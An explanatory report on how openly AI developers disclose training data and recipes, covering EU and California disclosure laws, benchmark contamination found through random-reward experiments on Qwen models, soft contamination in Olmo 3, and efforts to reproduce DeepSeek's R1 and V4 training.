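A partial release is very useful to other developers, who can train on the published part, and to researchers, who can study how NVIDIA filtered it. Anyone who finds a document there knows that NVIDIA had it in its training collection, but a document that isn't there may still be in the withheld part. NVIDIA chose what to publish according to its legal rights, so the withheld part probably contains more commercial and copyrighted material. A researcher who used the public part to estimate how much news or fiction the model was trained on could be badly wrong.

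Another compromise is to publish web addresses and let others download the pages. The developer avoids distributing copies of other people's work, and the list takes up far less storage. However, pages change and disappear. If the developer adds a checksum, a short code computed from the text, others can detect that a page has changed, but they can't use the code to recover the old version.

Permission to use the material can disappear too. Zingg and colleagues cite a Finnish news corpus whose licence changed, and the books in RedPajama, a dataset that imitates LLaMA's training mix. RedPajama's hosts withdrew the books because of a copyright complaint about Books3, so a researcher who wants to rebuild LLaMA's data today can't get all of it from RedPajama, even though Meta's original description is still public. Zingg and colleagues also consider a list of addresses insufficient, even if every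 address works, when the developer trained on a filtered version of the pages and hasn't released that version.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models, to disclose some information since 2 August 2025. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) lists the developers' four main duties: prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties but not from the copyright policy or the public summary.

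This exemption may leave regulators knowing less about an open-weight model's training data than about a closed model's. The Act requires technical documentation, mainly for regulators, that covers where the data came from and how the developer selected it. The developer of an exempt open-weight model doesn't have to prepare this documentation.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that a model is open source only if its licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it and its developer publishes information about its architecture and use, so uploading the weights to Hugging Face isn't enough. Several well-known open-weight models probably don't meet these conditions. Lambert notes that the licences of Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 require some businesses with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement, and he doesn't count such licences as open source.

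The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. DeepSeek's larger V4 model is close to this line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken

6 × (49 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (33 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

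This figure is 3 per cent below the threshold, but it leaves out post-training and most of the compute used for attention on long texts. DeepSeek may therefore have to provide the full documentation despite its permissive licence.

The copyright policy concerns a rule that lets developers copy text for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable form. Developers must have a way to detect and respect these reservations, which are usually made in robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two questions as unsettled: which other signals count, and whether the duty covers training outside the EU. Recital 106, in the Act's introduction, indicates that the duty does cover it if the developer later offers the model in Europe. This affects most of the leading open-weight models, which come from China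 and the United States.

Developers must use an official template for the public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls it a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its contents. The first part identifies the developer and the model and gives general information about the data. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other data. The third covers how the developer dealt with copyright reservations and illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers can give less detail about licensed data. Developers must publish the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model, by the day they place the model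 on the EU market.

The Act requires a summary to help people such as authors and publishers enforce their rights, so under Recital 107 it should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Even a perfect summary would be of limited use to a researcher trying to rebuild the dataset. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, don't need one until August 2027.

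For newer models, enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It first used its new powers later that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright compliance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies.

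### How open-weight developers have complied

At first most large developers ignored the template. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, written in late 2025 by the European digital policy group Open Future, found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions of the data for their new models. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched thoroughly and found four summaries, none from a leading developer. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4. Its answer to whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

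Enforcement seems to have changed this. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries by early August and 80 by December. Part of the increase may be due to a longer search, but all of the largest developers now publish summaries for at least some of their models.

At the start of December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed grades for the training data summaries of open-weight models. The lab checks each summary against up to 242 criteria and gives it two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency, meaning how clear and complete it is, and one for usefulness to someone who wants to act on it.

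| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | C+ | C |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | No summary found | No summary found |

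Developers that publish their training data get the best grades in this table, while those that publish only the weights do about as well as developers of closed models. Gemma 4 has the same grades as Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, and DeepSeek-V4 ranks below every Claude and GPT model the lab has graded. Whether a developer releases weights is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will disclose about its data.

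The grades measure how well a developer completed the template, not how much an outsider can learn about the data. Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed material, received B+ and A+, largely because the template requires little information about such data. It scored higher than NVIDIA, even though NVIDIA lets people download much of its training data. The lab also counts some optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law.

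The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, so website owners can't tell whether a developer used one that contains their pages. Under the template for the summaries, developers should also state which websites they crawled themselves, but the lab found no summary that did so. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which makes it difficult for websites to block them. Many summaries were also hard to find.

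In December the lab listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but didn't have one. They included IBM's Granite 4.2, Mistral's Devstral 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out three days after the duty took effect. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but by December DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance had also published them. The lab neither graded Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM nor listed them as missing a summary. This is a large gap in the assessment, since these are some of the most capable and popular open-weight families.

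The evidence is thinner for smaller developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application pages on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found only 1,394 that mentioned the AI Act. Most of these contained a short claim of compliance or a statement that users were responsible for it, with little about how anyone had complied. The low number doesn't show that the other developers were breaking the law, because a page can meet a requirement without mentioning the Act, and many of the projects are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose models. Some of the pages also show confusion about the Act. One developer claimed that it excluded their model because training had taken fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, but that figure comes from non-binding guidelines, not the Act itself.

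### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publicly describe their training data since January 2026. The law covers free and paid systems made available to Californians and has no exemption for open-source models. Developers must post a high-level summary that covers the sources or owners of their datasets, any copyrighted or personal information in them, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They must also disclose any use of synthetic data.

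The first responses to California's AB 2013 were vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes a short statement from OpenAI that mentions synthetic data and efforts to reduce personal information. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that it might train on copyrighted material and consumer information. A novelist could not tell from either statement whether the company had used her books. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to rely on its general consumer protection law to demand a better response.

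## How undisclosed training data has misled researchers

In 2025, researchers studying reinforcement learning on mathematics usually tested their methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had open weights and were good at mathematics. In the standard set-up, a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. A university group could download a Qwen2.5 model, train it with a new method and see whether its test score rose. But Alibaba had not released the models' original training data, which could have included the test questions.

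### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little to do with the right answers. The model initially scored 49.4 per cent on their main test, MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Deciding each reward by coin toss still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only a particular wrong answer to each question raised it by 24.1.

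A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model had already learned. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly improved little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards.

This cast doubt on a lot of recent research. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers that relied mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including some that reported large gains with little or no reliable feedback. They reran two such methods on a range of models. One trains on a single problem, and the other rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other models. A researcher who tested only Qwen could have credited a new method with gains that random rewards would nearly match.

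One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen some of the test questions. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, which were newer than the model's training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This is weak evidence because each year has only 30 questions.

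### Completing questions from memory

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by giving models only the start of each question. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest, "2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power?", and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

The table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60 per cent.

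| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 questions, but to only 2 per cent of those from LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. This is very hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in the training data, probably with worked solutions, which are available on GitHub. Alibaba may have included this material by accident, because it is difficult to remove every copy of a popular test from a web crawl.

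Contamination doesn't prove that random rewards worked by bringing back memorised answers. Wu and colleagues therefore built a test that Qwen could not have seen, called RandomCalculation. A program combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into calculations of up to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the researchers replaced the usual reward with a graded one:

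*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1),

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the right one. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If the right answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually outscored the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. When the researchers inverted the rewards, performance collapsed. They concluded that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

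The comparison is imperfect because RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in the kind of problem and reward. Long arithmetic may simply give a model fewer chances to switch to a better approach.

Wu and colleagues also found that many gains looked large because the starting scores were too low. The official chat template, a set of markers placed around each question, sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen's base models, which had not learned to use it. Without the template, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model already scored about as well as it did after reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue similarly that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat giving the original model a few worked examples in its prompt.

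### Memory, code or something else

Shao and colleagues originally emphasised a different explanation, that the extra training improved the model's answers by making it write code more often. Before this training, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model couldn't run the code and had to predict its output. It got 60.9 per cent of these answers right, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 per cent. Making the model start its answer by saying that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points.

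The habit of writing code is clearly part of the explanation, but not all of it. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the model no longer improved when rewarded for correct formatting, but it still improved when rewarded for wrong answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, although that model almost never wrote code.

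Qwen's memorisation is hard to separate from its use of code, because it may have learned the test questions together with Python solutions. Shao and colleagues found that the model could still answer familiar questions after they changed the numbers, which it could not do by reciting a stored answer. But when they retold a question as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised individual answers as well as types of question and how to solve them.

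The two explanations also share a possible mechanism. The training algorithm, GRPO, uses clipping to limit how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Random rewards push probabilities up and down, and clipping tends to pull back those that move too far. A token with a probability of 85 per cent can't rise by a fifth, the point at which clipping would apply, because that would take it above 100 per cent. Clipping therefore counteracts only its falls, and on balance likely tokens become even more likely. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues make clipping the main explanation and treat code as one example of what it can amplify. In Wu and colleagues' account, it amplifies memorised answers on MATH-500.

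Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for these memories inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They studied 128 MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. They built a detector for internal signs of recall and, whenever it fired, weakened 50 neurons linked to those signs. It fired on 79 of the 128 questions, and the model then got 19 of those 79 wrong again. It never fired on the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

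This is good evidence that some of the gains depended on recall, but 109 of the 128 answers survived. Yan and colleagues also treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They considered two tests contaminated, including MinervaMath, but Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only one of MinervaMath's 272 questions. Two of the eight authors work for Alibaba, yet the paper infers contamination from the model's behaviour, not from Alibaba's records of the training data.

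*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the strength of the model, because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. The paper also shows how much outsiders rely on a developer's word. The researchers believe their training questions were new to Qwen2.5-Math because Alibaba doesn't list the datasets among its sources. They can't check that the list is complete, and a question can also reach a model through an ordinary web page.

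The best evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards comes from a model with public checkpoints. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to OLMo 2 7B at successive points in its development, using newly generated arithmetic problems. The average gain was 4.3 points at the end of pre-training and 26.8 points after another 5 billion tokens, at the start of mid-training. The effect was erratic, exceeding 10 points at only three of twelve mid-training checkpoints, and at some checkpoints the model got worse.

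Mao and colleagues then trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more, so the accuracy of the answers can't fully explain the effect. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One run's score on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent, even though the training contained no questions the model could have memorised. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent.

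*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The contamination of MATH-500 is about as well established as it can be without access to the training data, and it probably explains much of why the effect is unusually large on Qwen. But random rewards can also bring out more general skills. Alibaba could have searched its data for the test questions, while outsiders spent more than a year on indirect experiments. A search would have removed one of the main uncertainties, though it would not have settled how random rewards work.

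### Reworded questions in Olmo 3

Truncating questions reveals only text that a model can recite. A model may also benefit from training on a reworded test question, which is much harder to detect from the weights. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) could study this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* because Ai2 publishes the training data of Olmo 3. The researchers, from Arb Research, Charles University and Oxford, looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it.

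Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 per cent of its pre-training mix, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used software to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and find the closest matches to each test question. A language model then judged whether the matches were duplicates, and a stronger model rechecked those it had flagged. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

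Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some real duplicates. But when checked against human labels, that judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of unrelated pairs as duplicates. With at least a hundred candidates per question, even a low error rate can produce a false duplicate for many questions, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second check. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the closest matches were duplicates.

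Ai2 had filtered test questions out of its data, but such filters mostly look for shared strings of words. Ai2's method would remove only 5.8 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 per cent of the MBPP ones. All the filters the researchers tried, including those described by OpenAI and Anthropic, would together remove 10.9 and 0.6 per cent. The researchers also found that at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports results, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since fixed this.

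To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent on both halves. The training helped with new questions from the same test but did not improve the model's score on a different set of detective stories, a pattern the researchers call shallow generalisation. The comparison is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those stories throughout.

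Results on the other tests were mixed. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and one way of rewording them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the half of MBPP they came from and by 7.2 points on the other half. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3 to 67 per cent, which looks more like real learning.

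In a final experiment, the researchers used a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question, so they put four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 examples. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on a clean set. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models outscored the clean ones on the other 125 questions by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

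These figures probably overstate what happens in practice. Reworded MuSR questions made up 5 per cent of the training set, but the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, and the dose was based on simple Python exercises instead. For Olmo 3, the clean model also got worse late in training. The contaminated model's final score was only about 5 points higher than the clean model's score after five passes, though a developer could still present a difference of that size as progress.

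Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. They could find the duplicates only because Ai2 published its data, and a developer that keeps its data private avoids this kind of criticism. Holding the findings against Ai2 would discourage other developers from being open.

### Which conclusions need the data

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much access different scientific claims require. A closed service is enough to show that something is possible. If a chatbot produces a correct proof, others can check it without knowing how the company built the chatbot.

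Researchers have a harder time supporting claims about a model's general behavior when they can use it only through a closed service. The company may change or retire the model, and hidden instructions, filters and tools can affect its answers. The service also usually returns only the text of an answer, not the probabilities of the words. Suppose a camper in a story has no pillow and fills an old sweater with something. A researcher may want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", even if it would generate neither word. With open weights, she can calculate both probabilities and keep a fixed copy of the model for others to check.

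Michaelov and colleagues therefore conclude that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models, and for explanations based on behaviour. Open weights are only sometimes enough for explanations of a model's internal workings. Research on how training data affect behaviour often also requires the data, intermediate checkpoints or several training runs.

The Qwen episode shows that Michaelov and colleagues' approval of open weights for comparisons holds for claims about scores, but not always for claims about the abilities those scores are supposed to measure. The finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training with random rewards is reliable, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to repeat it. But researchers usually want to know about mathematical ability, and the score was a poor measure of that. Even a simple comparison with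 Llama on MATH-500 was misleading about the size of Qwen's advantage, although Wu and colleagues' clean test suggests that Qwen really was better at mathematics. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort results.

Open weights were still enough to expose the problem. Shao and colleagues needed them to train Qwen with random rewards and repeat the experiment on other models, and Wu and colleagues used them to test Qwen's memory. Other researchers can take the same precautions by including random rewards as a baseline, trying several model families and using questions newer than the models. These checks can show that a gain is suspect, but they are much less useful for finding its cause.

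Contamination is hard to rule out even when the training data are published. Converting the 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3 text for the search took about two days on eight high-end GPUs, and that covered only 1 per cent of the pre-training mix.

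## Training recipes and attempts to rebuild released models

To rebuild a released model, an outsider would need its training recipe as well as its data. The recipe includes the order of the training stages, the mixture of data in each stage, the settings and the code. For reinforcement learning, it also includes the questions used in training, the rules for scoring the model's answers, and the environments, which are programs the model can act in, such as simulated computers.

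Developers usually explain a model's architecture and training algorithms, and many list the main pre-training settings. They tend to disclose much less about practice questions, scoring and code. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of fully open models, open releases most rarely disclose the pipelines that produce training data.

### Exact settings and missing parts in DeepSeek-V4

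DeepSeek gives precise figures for V4's pre-training, all of which another developer could copy. The larger of the two models, V4-Pro, processed 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, or 350,000 steps or slightly more. Its learning rate peaked at 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and fell to a tenth of that by the end. The training sequences were about 4,000 tokens long at first, and DeepSeek lengthened them in stages to 1 million. *DeepSeek-V4* also lists the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that computes how each batch changes the weights.

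DeepSeek also reports that the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, sometimes jumped during training, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. It traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router seemed to make worse. To limit these values, DeepSeek clamped one part of each expert's calculation to between −10 and 10 and capped another part at 10. It also used anticipatory routing, which chooses the experts for each token with a slightly older copy of the weights, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer change in step. Anticipatory routing switches on automatically after a jump and adds about 20 per cent to the training time while it is on.

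Other developers can copy only the first remedy exactly. DeepSeek doesn't specify how old the older weights are or how long anticipatory routing stays on, so others would have to find workable values by trial and error, which is expensive with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters.

The account of post-training has larger gaps. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and the use of tools, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model, in a process called on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the teachers. It does this by minimising

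*L* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* × *D*<sub>KL</sub>(model ‖ teacher *i*),

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight given to teacher *i*, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all 128,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary, because looking only at the token the model chose made training unstable. But it doesn't publish the values of *w<sub>i</sub>*, noting only that they typically reflect the importance of each teacher.

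Scoring is even harder to copy. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model being trained also grades answers against written rubrics. DeepSeek doesn't publish the rubrics or say how many tasks it used. It trained V4's reasoning modes with different penalties for long answers but doesn't give the penalties. For most other reinforcement learning settings, it refers readers to its earlier papers. It describes at length a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once, but doesn't describe the tasks the models practised on them. The report includes the instruction that switches on V4's most thorough reasoning mode, which is useful for running the model but not for rebuilding it. The ETH researchers count V4's pipeline as closed because DeepSeek hasn't released the code for the full run.

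These gaps matter much less to someone who only wants to train V4 further, which takes a recipe but not necessarily DeepSeek's. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained both V4 models on problems in operations research, such as scheduling and transport planning. V4-Pro's average score on such problems rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent. The team had to prepare its own data, including 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and rework the training software for Huawei's Ascend chips. The open-source recipe it started from used only 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity for useful calculations, and the team raised this to 34.22 per cent.

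### DeepSeek-R1 and the GRPO algorithm

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, prompted several attempts to repeat its training. It roughly matched OpenAI's closed o1 model at mathematics, scoring 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME questions to o1's 79.2, and DeepSeek had published the algorithm used to train it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the V3 base model. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

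The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question. A program scores them, and GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse it is than the rest of the group:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for answer *i*. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

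Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so rare successes and rare failures have the largest effect.

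If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Such groups become more common as a model improves. DeepSeek used groups of 16, and a model that answers a question correctly 98 per cent of the time has a 0.98<sup>16</sup> ≈ 72 per cent chance of getting all 16 right, so most of the computing time spent on such questions is wasted.

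An older algorithm, PPO, works out advantages with a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. This model is usually about as large as the one in training, so GRPO saves a lot of memory by using the group's average instead. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. For each token, it maximises the smaller of

*ρA* and clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*,

where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function forces *ρ* to stay between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. If *ε* is 0.2, the model gains nothing by making a token in a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before. GRPO also subtracts a small penalty when the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

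### Repeating DeepSeek's result with DAPO

DeepSeek also applied R1-Zero's method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, which then scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024. The base model's weights are public, so others could start from the same model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University did so in *DAPO* (March 2025). Their plain GRPO run reached only 30 per cent. After they added five changes one after another, the model reached 50 per cent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

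| Change | Effect | AIME 2024 score after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token the same weight | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

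Two of the changes concern answers that are too long. By default, training cuts off an answer that reaches the length limit and penalizes it, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Ignoring these answers raised the score by 6 points. Yu and colleagues later added a penalty that grows linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at 20,480.

Clip-Higher addresses a side effect of clipping. With the usual *ε* of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent in one round, but the limit doesn't hold back tokens that are already likely. The model therefore soon stopped trying unusual approaches, and its answers to some questions became almost identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, because they expected a looser lower limit to drive some tokens' probabilities to zero.

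The token-level loss gives all tokens equal weight. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. This made it hard to discourage long, repetitive answers. The change added only one point, but it made training more stable.

The largest gain, 8 points, came from dynamic sampling, which deals with the zero advantages described above. The system discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full.

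Yu and colleagues also published their code and about 17,000 practice questions, which they had rewritten so that every answer is a whole number. One question originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the new version, the answer has the form *k* − *m*√*n* and the task is to find *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19. A program can check a whole number more reliably than a formula, so fewer correct answers are marked wrong.

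The 17-point gap between the plain run and DeepSeek's shows that the published algorithm was not enough to repeat the result. Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. Their success with five changes doesn't show that DeepSeek made the same ones, and some of the gap may come from different training questions. The gain from each change also depends on the order in which the team added them. Because both teams started from the same Qwen2.5 weights, contamination with AIME questions probably affects the scores more than the comparison between them.

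### What the revised R1 paper added

DeepSeek published a much longer version of the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. The additions include the settings of the Qwen run, so readers can compare the two teams' methods.

| Setting | DeepSeek's Qwen run | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers generated at a time | 8,192 | 8,192 |
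| Updates from each set of answers | 16 | 16 |
| Maximum answer length | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Weight of the penalty for drifting | 0.001 | No penalty |

The DeepSeek and DAPO set-ups are similar in most respects, but DeepSeek allowed much longer answers. It probably cut off fewer of them, which would have made DAPO's two changes for overlong answers less necessary. Those changes account for 9 points of DAPO's 20-point gain.

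Clipping may be a more important difference. DeepSeek reveals that it set *ε* to 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning and that this setting "plays a crucial role in training". With an *ε* of 10, a token's probability can grow elevenfold in one round. The lower limit has no effect, because 1 − 10 is negative and a ratio of probabilities can't be. Anyone who had used the published formula with the usual value of 0.2 would have had an *ε* 50 times smaller. DeepSeek doesn't give *ε* for the Qwen run, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap clipping explains.

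The revised paper also breaks down the practice questions by subject (26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic) and does the same for the 800,000 fine-tuning examples. It includes the prompt DeepSeek gave V3 to judge answers, gives the size of the datasets used to train the reward models, and reports that the work done on top of V3 cost $294,000.

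Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of 208,000 questions. But the four subjects add up to only 80,000, or 88,000 with some bug-fixing problems that DeepSeek mentions separately. R1-Zero may have used questions that the paper doesn't list, or one of the figures may be wrong, which someone with the dataset or the training logs could check.

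### Open R1

Hugging Face set out to publicly rebuild all of R1's training. *Open R1* (2025) divides the work into three steps: reproducing the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, repeating the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and training a base model into a finished reasoning model through several stages.

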